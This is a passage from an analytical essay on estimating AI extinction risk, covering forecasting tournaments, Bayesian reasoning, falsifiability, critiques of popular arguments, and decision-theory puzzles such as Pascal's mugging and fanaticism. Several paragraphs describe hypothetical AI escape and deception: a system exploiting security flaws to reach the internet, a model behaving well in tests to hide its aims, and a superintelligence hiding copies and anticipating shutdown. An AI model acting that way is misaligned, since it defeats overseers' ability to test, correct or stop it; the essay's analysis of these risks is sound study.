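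A stronger reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safety rule would remove the whole risk but do as much harm as a 1% chance of catastrophe. A government that knows this and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Marcus quotes a doctoral researcher who points out that a figure for the risk matters only in relation to particular decisions. If every credible estimate is above 1%, nobody needs to settle on one. If some are 0.4% and others 3%, the decision depends on which are right, and leaving out the figures hides this.

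Narayanan and Kapoor propose instead that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible where such policies exist. But they also reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they expect these to increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Saying that a policy increases a risk means comparing the risk with and without it, and if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can make that comparison with confidence. Englander added that policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

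In another footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk, saying that the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict freedom. This is a defensible principle about when governments may use force, but it is a one-sided way to estimate the risk, since someone who looks only for errors that inflate a figure will tend to end up with one that is too low.

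Another reader asked what the estimates assume about people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but estimating the risk under each policy a government is considering would be enough.

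### What surveys and tournaments have found

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. They spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups were meant to converge, but in most areas they did not.

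Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, if anyone, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than subject experts. The tournament's own results do not support this preference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have answers so far. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the progress that AI actually made on four benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%. For instance, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

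Across all topics, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a program that assumed nothing would change. Participants' accuracy was also not correlated with their estimates of long-term risks. The results so far therefore give no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%, but they do give anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress in AI a reason to reconsider it.

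Later surveys asked other people about other events. The first column of this table includes the number of answers where it is known.

| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power, from AI | 5% |
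| Leaders in work on existential risk, February 2026 (59) | Extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience of a Harvard event, 2026 | Extinction or severe loss of power from AI | 40–60% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The figures for AI researchers and the Harvard audience are from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The researchers' mean was 16.2%, much higher than their median, because a minority gave very high answers. The Harvard figure was collected before the event, and people who choose to attend a discussion of AI risk are not typical of the public. The same problem affects the 59 leaders, who were attending a meeting on existential risk.

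The newest panel results are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It defines rapid progress as AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. If progress is that rapid, the median expert expects a 15% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe from any cause that kills a tenth of humanity, and a 10% chance of one from AI alone. Humanity might recover from most such catastrophes, so these figures cannot show that estimates of extinction risk have risen since 2022.

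The definition of "catastrophe" can affect a probability estimate more than the choice of experts does. The median member of this panel gave at most a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, even if progress is rapid. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 risks from AI a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by the same year. These results are compatible because "catastrophic" in the MIT study included $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. Citing that study as evidence that extinction is likely equivocates on the word "catastrophic".

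People's estimates of extinction risk depend on the format in which they answer. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, but roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they completed the phrase "1 in …". People who had a definite probability in mind would have given nearly the same answer in either format.

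### What the disagreement shows

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the risk by well-known figures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it below 0.01%. When people with access to much the same evidence differ by a factor of 10,000, at least one of them is a poor guide to the risk. But their disagreement does not show that the risk is small, or justify assuming that it is zero. Someone who trusted both groups in the 2022 tournament equally could average their medians and get about 1.7%.

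Agreement among forecasters would not prove much either, unless they had reached it independently. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor add that later forecasters may start from the tournament's published medians and adjust them only slightly.

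Knowing which premises experts disagree about is more useful than knowing only the percentages they give, because research can make progress on the disputed premises. *Why They Disagree* used language models to compare opposing arguments about existential risk on a popular podcast. In 7,477 pairs of arguments, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes and 26% forecasts, while only 19% concerned present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether friendly AI systems could undo the damage done by hostile ones.

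Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that if AI is supposed to kill people by helping someone design a virus, the probability depends on facts about viruses that AI researchers have not established. Talking Points Memo also complains that AI company employees assign probabilities without any framework for doing so, and agrees with Marcus that most of them know very little about the fields in which they imagine the disaster starting. This is a good reason to give their figures less weight, but not to replace them with lower ones.

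### Extraordinary claims

Many critics say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim has a prior probability, meaning its probability before the evidence, of 1 in 1,000, and the evidence is 100 times likelier if the claim is true. The odds rise from 1/999 to 100/999, which is a probability of about 9%. The same evidence leads to very different conclusions from other starting points:

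| Prior probability | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |

The slogan is right that a claim with a low prior needs evidence with a high likelihood ratio, but that evidence can be ordinary. A particular lottery ticket may have a one in ten million chance of winning, yet a newspaper report is enough to convince nearly everyone that it has won, because newspapers very rarely print a wrong number and would hardly ever print that one by mistake. Modest pieces of evidence can also combine into strong evidence. Three independent pieces, each five times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, have a combined likelihood ratio of 125.

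The dispute is then about the prior. Extinction from AI looks extraordinary if AI is compared with the thousands of earlier inventions that did not wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, prefers a different comparison. Benthall reports that Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. On that comparison, the extraordinary claim is that people will stay in control of machines far more capable than themselves. Bayes's rule does not determine which comparison to use. This is the reference class problem again, and calling one side's claim extraordinary assumes an answer to it.

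The slogan also sets the wrong standard for the threat argument, whose conclusion is only that catastrophe is likely enough to take seriously. A 9% chance of extinction would be more than enough to establish that conclusion, even though the claim that extinction will happen would probably be false.

### The calculation about the atmosphere

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (September 2026) recommends that the AI debate follow the discipline of the scientists working towards the atomic bomb. In 1942 they asked whether an explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not release energy faster than the air would lose it, and the first test went ahead three years later. The article also objects that talk of extinction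 makes almost any precaution seem justified, although one can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity.

That objection is correct, but severity does affect how much checking is worthwhile. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a toaster will fail hardly justifies an investigation, while the same chance of burning the atmosphere justifies a very thorough one.

The example also fits the article's title badly. The scientists who raised the possibility that the atmosphere would ignite had no extraordinary evidence for it, only a hypothesis that nobody could yet rule out. That was reason enough to investigate before the test. In practice, the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to set off the bomb.

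The scientists did have a good model, because they knew from physics which quantities to compare. Nobody can yet calculate in this way whether people would keep control of a superhuman machine. Supporters of the threat argument cannot infer from this that people would lose control, nor can critics claim the reassurance that such a calculation might give. Tests of a system's abilities and behaviour are a partial substitute, because they cover only some of the situations the system could face.

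### Claims that nothing could refute

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is false. *Why They Disagree* sets out Andreessen's wider case against the risk, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Arguments for existential risk from AI make no testable predictions.
2. Claims without testable predictions are religious speculation, not science.
3. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary proof.
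4. The arguments contradict themselves, because they describe AI as both immensely powerful and easily derailed.

So the arguments are unfounded speculation, not a legitimate scientific concern.

Line 4 fails because a system can be very good at finding means and still have a bad goal, and line 3 depends on the disputed prior. Line 1 is partly right. "AI will destroy humanity by 2035" is falsifiable, since people can check in 2036, but "AI will destroy humanity one day" sets no deadline. Neither outcome would refute a claim that the risk is 10%. The same is true of a 10% chance of rain, but people can check hundreds of such forecasts to see whether it rained on about a tenth of those days, and there will be no such series for extinction.

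The steps that lead to the conclusion are easier to test. *Why They Disagree* contrasts Andreessen with Yudkowsky, who argues that a capable enough system could find security flaws and reach the internet by itself, and would prefer this to asking people to copy it. Testers can give existing systems the opportunity to do this and observe how they behave. The results would not settle how a much more capable system would behave, but they should change the estimate.

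A supporter can still make the argument untestable by claiming that a model that misbehaves in a test shows the danger and one that behaves well must be scheming. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would behave well in the test 90% of the time, because it hides its aims, while a safe one would do so 99% of the time. Bad behaviour then raises the probability of danger from 20% to 71%, and good behaviour lowers it to 18.5%. Good behaviour may be only weak evidence of safety, but it must be some evidence if bad behaviour is evidence of danger.

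Critics can also make claims that are hard to refute. LeCun argues that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, in a continuing game of cat and mouse. If a failed countermeasure counts as just one round of that game, no disaster short of extinction could refute this. To make the claim testable, LeCun would have to specify how quickly countermeasures should appear and how much damage they should prevent.

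### Three popular arguments against the risk

Arguments against the risk need the same scrutiny. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out three common ones as numbered premises. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but readers can judge the premises for themselves.

According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed bills against fake videos and vetoed one aimed at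 catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues allow that there may be some distraction. Even a lot of distraction would not be evidence that the risk is small, since a warning can distract people and still be true.

The Argument from Human Frailty begins with the premise that AI threatens humanity only when combined with human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice. There are already good reasons to reduce these failings, and doing so would also reduce the risk. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent machine takes over.

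Swoboda and colleagues suggest a counterexample in which separate groups of researchers each act reasonably but their results combine into something dangerous. A defender can reply that failing to foresee the combination was also a human failing. But if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the premise is unfalsifiable and no longer helps identify which failings to correct. Identifying them may require studying the scenarios dismissed in the argument.

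The Checkpoints Argument is that people will have several chances to stop a superintelligent machine. They can decide not to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, deny it weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the conclusion as a claim that people are able to prevent the catastrophe. That may well be true, but it does not follow that they will. To conclude that people probably will prevent it, critics who make this argument would have to show that people are likely to recognise a dangerous system and to cooperate in stopping it.

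However, Swoboda and colleagues dismiss the later checkpoints too quickly. From Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, they infer that it would probably acquire resources without help, hide copies of itself and anticipate any attempt to switch it off. By definition, the machine would be better than people at such tasks, but this does not show that the tasks are possible in every situation. A brilliant prisoner may still be unable to escape a well-built cell. How many copies a machine could hide depends on facts about computers and security, which need separate evidence.

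Their case against the earliest checkpoint is better because it uses such evidence. No leading AI company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, when the companies had less to lose by stopping than they do now. Some newer evidence supports the other side. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", though it is much easier to call for restraint than to practise it.

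## Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Supporters of the priority argument multiply the probability of an AI catastrophe by an enormous loss, so they do not have to show that the catastrophe is probable. Critics call this reasoning Pascal's mugging and object that it would also justify giving money to a stranger whose story, however absurd, involves a large enough loss.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) is named after the wager of the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. A common reply is that some other god might reward only atheists, and that infinite rewards on both sides cancel out. *Pascal's Mugging* describes a version with finite stakes, in which a stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five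 dollars. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is larger still.

The stranger is almost certainly lying. But one formal version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Suppose the chance that the stranger can kill ten people by magic is one in a quadrillion, and that each time he raises the number of people from n to 10^n, the chance falls to a millionth of what it was.

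| Threatened deaths | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10<sup>−15</sup> | 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>−21</sup> | 10<sup>−11</sup> |
| 10<sup>10,000,000,000</sup> | 10<sup>−27</sup> | 10<sup>9,999,999,973</sup> |

By the third threat, the number of deaths has left the falling probability far behind.

One commenter replied that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if he gets the money, so the two possibilities cancel out. They cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that the slightest difference, multiplied by such a large number, would outweigh everything else. He worried about an AI that calculated this way, since it would have no common sense to stop it. He would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory solution.

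*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return 100 livres the next day. Pascal gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the mugger offers 20,000 livres instead. Pascal answers that he finds this promise much harder to believe. This is a good answer, because a promise 200 times as large has no higher expected value if it is at most 1/200 as likely to come true.

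The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. This is a mistake, because he has given one probability for promises of every size. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, which is worth 100 days in expectation. The wallet is worth only one day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

Pascal could have insisted that the probability always falls in proportion to the size of the promised reward. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a rule of this kind, under which the larger a group of people is, the less likely it is that one person can affect them all. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who followed it strictly would have to reject even overwhelming evidence that their actions would affect a vast number of people.

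### Bostrom's billionth of a billionth

Critics of the priority argument often quote a calculation from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013). It starts from estimates of how many people could live if no catastrophe happens. On the lowest estimate, a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. A much higher estimate, which includes minds running on computers, is 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Bostrom gives the higher estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, but still writes that lowering existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" has 100 billion times the expected value of saving a billion people.

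His inputs give a different answer:

- The expected number of lives at stake is 1% of 10<sup>52</sup>, or 10<sup>50</sup>.
- The reduction in risk is 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> = 10<sup>−20</sup>.
- The reduction is therefore worth 10<sup>50</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives.
- The printed figure is 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>20</sup> lives.

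The printed figure is ten billion times too low, but Bostrom's calculation from the lowest estimate is correct. A millionth of a percentage point is 10<sup>−8</sup>, and 10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> lives is 100 million lives, or a hundred times a million.

Correcting the mistake strengthens Bostrom's case, but it is a bad sign that a calculation can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing its conclusion. With stakes this large, almost any effort would seem worthwhile, even one no more likely to prevent a catastrophe than a person is to guess a 20-digit number on the first try. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, discusses a similar calculation from an earlier paper of Bostrom's. He finds it troubling because someone who gave up a hundred thousand lives for such a small reduction in risk would almost certainly have given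 them up for nothing.

Bostrom is more cautious than the quotation suggests. He writes only that "one might" argue this way, and adds in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems. His own dialogue shows where such reasoning can lead, and a sequel, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, connects that dialogue to the argument about humanity's future. Its mugger asks a stranger in a pub for a pint. He doesn't need to claim magical powers, because he can appeal to the tiny chance that an ordinary action will affect the whole future of humanity.

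### The devil's 50,000 trades

The underlying view, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that for any certain gain and any probability above zero, there is a gain so large that having that probability of getting it is better. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be must accept this. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10<sup>15</sup> lives would be better than saving 1,000 for certain. The matching view about losses is that, for any certain loss, a tiny chance of a large enough loss is worse.

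Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that avoiding fanaticism is harder than it sounds. They imagine that God gives a dying man a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The man accepts, and the devil offers another swap, again for ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous probability.

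| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them the man dies the same night. The general argument is:

1. Whatever the prize and its probability, a sufficiently larger prize with a slightly lower probability is better.
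2. Enough slight reductions will bring a probability from 100% down to any level above zero.
3. If each option in a series is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

So for any certain prize, there is a better option that almost certainly yields nothing.

The conclusion is fanaticism, and the argument doesn't use expected value. Line 2 is simple arithmetic, so anyone who rejects fanaticism has to reject line 1 or line 3.

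Someone who rejects line 3 can rank the tickets in a circle, with each better than the one before and the first better than the last. Like the purchasing program with circular preferences, they could lose money by paying for one swap after another. Beckstead and Thomas mention the option of rejecting line 3 but do not pursue it.

They call the rejection of line 1 timidity. A timid person thinks that for some prize and some slight drop in its probability, no increase in the prize would compensate. One way to reach this view is to put an upper limit on utility.

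Timidity has strange consequences too. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory ranks this at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose the raffle is changed so that a winning ticket has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is surely better, since at worst the change means one fewer life is saved. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives and otherwise saves nobody. Every change was an improvement, but the timid theory ranks the final raffle no higher than the original.

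Beckstead and Thomas's other main example concerns a place that nobody can reach. Project B has a 1 in 10 trillion chance of creating 1,000 good lives, while project C has a 1 in 10 chance of creating a quadrillion. C is plainly better. But suppose that a distant galaxy happens to contain 1,000 good lives in exactly those cases where C would succeed. The total number of lives is then:

| | If C would succeed | If B would succeed | Otherwise |
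|---|---|---|---|
| We fund B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| We fund C | 1 quadrillion + 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

B now offers a far smaller total than C, with a very slightly higher probability. In some such cases, a timid theory implies that C is no better than B, solely because of a galaxy that neither project affects.

### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) concludes that we should accept fanaticism. Wilkinson considers a donor with $2,000, which would certainly save one life if spent on malaria bednets. The donor could instead fund research on positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day support infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

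He gives little weight to the feeling that this is absurd, because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-match rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to distrust intuitions about a 1% risk, but a weaker reason to think it is wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

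Wilkinson's most original argument concerns the Indus Valley civilisation of the Bronze Age, about which archaeologists know little. Suppose a woman rejects fanaticism and would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large. She cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, including events in the Indus Valley, but is extremely unsure how much value those events had.

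For any total, saving one life brings the world up to it only if the world would otherwise have been exactly one life short. If her uncertainty is wide enough, the chance of that may be one in a billion. The gamble brings the world up to the total whenever the world would otherwise have fallen short and the gamble pays off. If the world would have fallen short half the time, the chance of both happening is one in two million. With the right kind of uncertainty, the gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching any total as saving one life for certain, and a better chance of reaching some totals. The gamble is therefore better by a widely accepted principle called stochastic dominance.

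However, if archaeologists told her exactly how much value there had been in the Indus Valley, she would prefer the certain life again, whatever the answer was. She knows this in advance, so she has to choose against a judgement she is sure she would make if she knew more. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell shows that fanatics have the same problem. In one lottery, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and creates 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected number of lives is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, so on that measure the lottery is better than any result it can have. Fanaticism implies that some lotteries are better than any of their possible results in this way. If a fanatic swaps one of them for a slightly better one that runs separately, the old lottery, still undrawn, will be better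 than whatever result the new one gives. The fanatic is therefore certain to regret the swap. Russell proves that the principle behind Wilkinson's objection, combined with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false.

He raises a similar problem for the argument about the distant galaxy, which relies on the idea that things we cannot affect should make no difference to how we rank our options. Let W be the lottery just described. Lotteries X and Y use the same tosses plus one extra coin:

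| Extra coin, and toss on which the first heads comes | Heads, 1st | Heads, 2nd | Heads, 3rd | Tails, 1st | Tails, 2nd | Tails, 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X gives 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4 and 7 with probability 1/8. That is always one fewer than W gives with the same probability, so W is better than X, and for the same reason better than Y. If distant events make no difference, then W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But both arrangements give the same number of lives in every case. So if only the number of lives matters, distant events must sometimes make a difference.

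A version limited to lotteries with finitely many possible results escapes this problem and still supports fanaticism. Russell sees no clear reason to accept the limited version except the appeal of the general one, which is false. He leaves the question open and finds every consistent view strange. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that rejecting fanaticism in every case conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse.

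Critics cannot treat fanaticism as a simple reasoning error, since every alternative has serious problems. But a case for AI safety that depends on fanaticism has a very controversial premise.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes that we treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested the same in 1714. One of Monton's reasons is that we live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to win a gamble with odds like the mugger's.

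Wilkinson replies that moral decisions are different, because so many people make them that some will succeed despite the low odds. This reply works for one-in-a-million chances but not for much smaller ones. If 8 billion people each took one gamble a day for a century, with a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of winning each time, the chance that anyone would ever win would be about 1 in 340,000. To answer this, Wilkinson has to suppose, as he does in a note, that infinitely many people in the universe make such decisions.

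A bigger problem for thresholds is that we can divide almost any risk into parts that each fall below them. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5%. There are about 650,000 hours until then, so the average risk per hour is about 1 in 13 million. Someone who applies the threshold to each hour separately will ignore the whole 5%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers this dependence on how we divide up the possibilities one of the serious drawbacks of ignoring improbable ones.

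Beckstead and Thomas describe a repaired rule that uses the probability of an outcome at least as bad as the one being considered. For the AI catastrophe, that probability is at least 5% however finely we divide the time, so the risk counts. But the repaired rule is still timid. It also gives almost no weight to a catastrophe just below the threshold, however terrible, and full weight to one just above it. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that one way of deciding which small probabilities to keep leads back to fanatical verdicts.

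A series of choices raises the same difficulty as a series of hours. If a factory runs a 1 in 2 million risk of an explosion every day, its owner can ignore each day's risk, but over twenty years the risk comes to about 1 in 270. A sensible threshold therefore has to apply to the whole policy rather than to each day's decision.

### Whether AI risk is a Pascalian wager

These puzzles bear on AI only if the probabilities involved are tiny. In his 2009 post *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky complained that people hear of a large payoff and immediately think of Pascal's wager. In his view, the wager's flaw is the minute probability, not the size of the reward. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* likewise objects to calling every argument with a low probability and huge stakes a Pascal's mugging.

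Häggström has also disavowed Pascalian wagers, although his test of whether the risk is above zero would let them in.

Published estimates of the risk are far higher than that. The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 gave 5%. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, notes that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 38 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger. The sources of these figures are open to doubt, but dividing every figure by ten still leaves a risk of at least 1 in 2,600.

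It is also hard to be confident that a risk like this is extremely small. Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a tiny probability, most of the risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a critic calculates that the risk from AI is one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk is 2%. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 5,000. This point helps the mugger much less, because even if Pascal's reasons for dismissing him are flawed, there is still hardly any reason to believe in his magic.

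A precaution is not fanatical just because it will probably prove unnecessary. In an example of Russell's, Kayla has a slight cough, most likely from an allergy, and misses her mother's birthday to avoid the risk of giving her grandfather COVID-19. She disappoints her mother, probably for nothing, but her choice is reasonable.

### The chance that one person makes the difference

Even if the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, contributing to its prevention can still be close to a Pascalian wager. For a donor or researcher, the relevant probability is the chance that their own contribution prevents the catastrophe, which may be millions of times lower than the chance of the catastrophe itself. Someone who cites the 5% figure to show that a particular donation is not a long shot confuses these two probabilities.

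Voting raises the same issue. Suppose the chance that one vote decides a national election is 1 in 10 million, and that electing the better government would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people. The vote is then worth an expected $1,000 to the public, although it will almost certainly not change the result. Few people would call it fanatical to vote for that reason.

Part of the explanation is that voters who act together have a good chance of success. If everyone on one side stayed at home because a single vote is so unlikely to matter, that side would lose. If 1,000 researchers could together cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, each would on average have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it. If they all ignored that chance because it fell below some threshold, the whole reduction would be lost. By contrast, if a million people with separate chances of 1 in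 10 quadrillion all paid the mugger, the chance that even one would receive the reward would be only 1 in 10 billion. Acting together would not help much with Bostrom's reduction of 10<sup>−20</sup> either. If all 8 billion people alive achieved one each, the total reduction would still be less than 1 in 10 billion.

The comparison with voting has limits. The thousand-and-first researcher may contribute much less than the average, perhaps because the others have already taken the most promising projects. Voters also know which side their vote helps, whereas research meant to make AI safer might instead speed up the development of dangerous systems. If a project has an estimated 10 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and an 8 in a million chance of causing one, it lowers the risk by only 2 in a million. A small error in either estimate could mean that the project raises the risk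 instead.

The size of the sacrifice also matters. Some philosophers defend acting on tiny probabilities by comparing it to wearing seatbelts and helmets, which people do although the risk on any one trip is tiny. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that this behaviour is not fanatical but denies that it justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. Wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, and over a lifetime of trips it reduces a risk that is not tiny.

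Gowers gives an example that avoids most of these difficulties. In 2026 he agreed to advise a new institute that recruits mathematicians to work on AI safety, though he was unsure how worried to be. He argues that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million). This counts only people alive now, and the mathematicians as a group would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction, which is well within the range of risks that people ordinarily take seriously.

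The 0.1% has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 5% to 4.9%. If it meant a thousandth of a 5% risk, the expected number of lives saved would be 410,000.

Even a much smaller effect could be worth paying for. Suppose the institute employed 1,000 mathematicians for a year at a total cost of $100 million. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that bednets prevent one child's death for every $3,710, so $100 million spent on them would save about 27,000 lives. The mathematicians would match that by reducing the risk of extinction by about 0.00033 percentage points, roughly 1/300 of the 0.1 points Gowers supposes. Each mathematician would then have a 1 in 300 million chance of being the one who prevents extinction, saving 27 lives in expectation. But Gowers's figure is a supposition, and nobody has yet measured how much a year of such work reduces the risk, if at all.

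## Utilities without an upper limit

Gowers multiplied a probability by 8.2 billion lives, which gives a definite answer. A calculation covering everything that might ever happen adds up infinitely many such products, and the total may be infinite or may not exist. This problem can arise with any unbounded utility function, which sets no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Some critics conclude that calculations about the distant future are meaningless, including those behind many versions of the priority argument.

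### The St Petersburg game

The lottery that Russell used against fanatics, in which the number of lives doubles with each toss, is a version of the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli first proposed in 1713. In the usual form, the prizes are $2, $4, $8 and so on, and each possible result adds $1 to the expected prize, making it infinite. Anyone who maximises expected money should therefore pay any price to play, despite a 75% chance of winning $4 or less.

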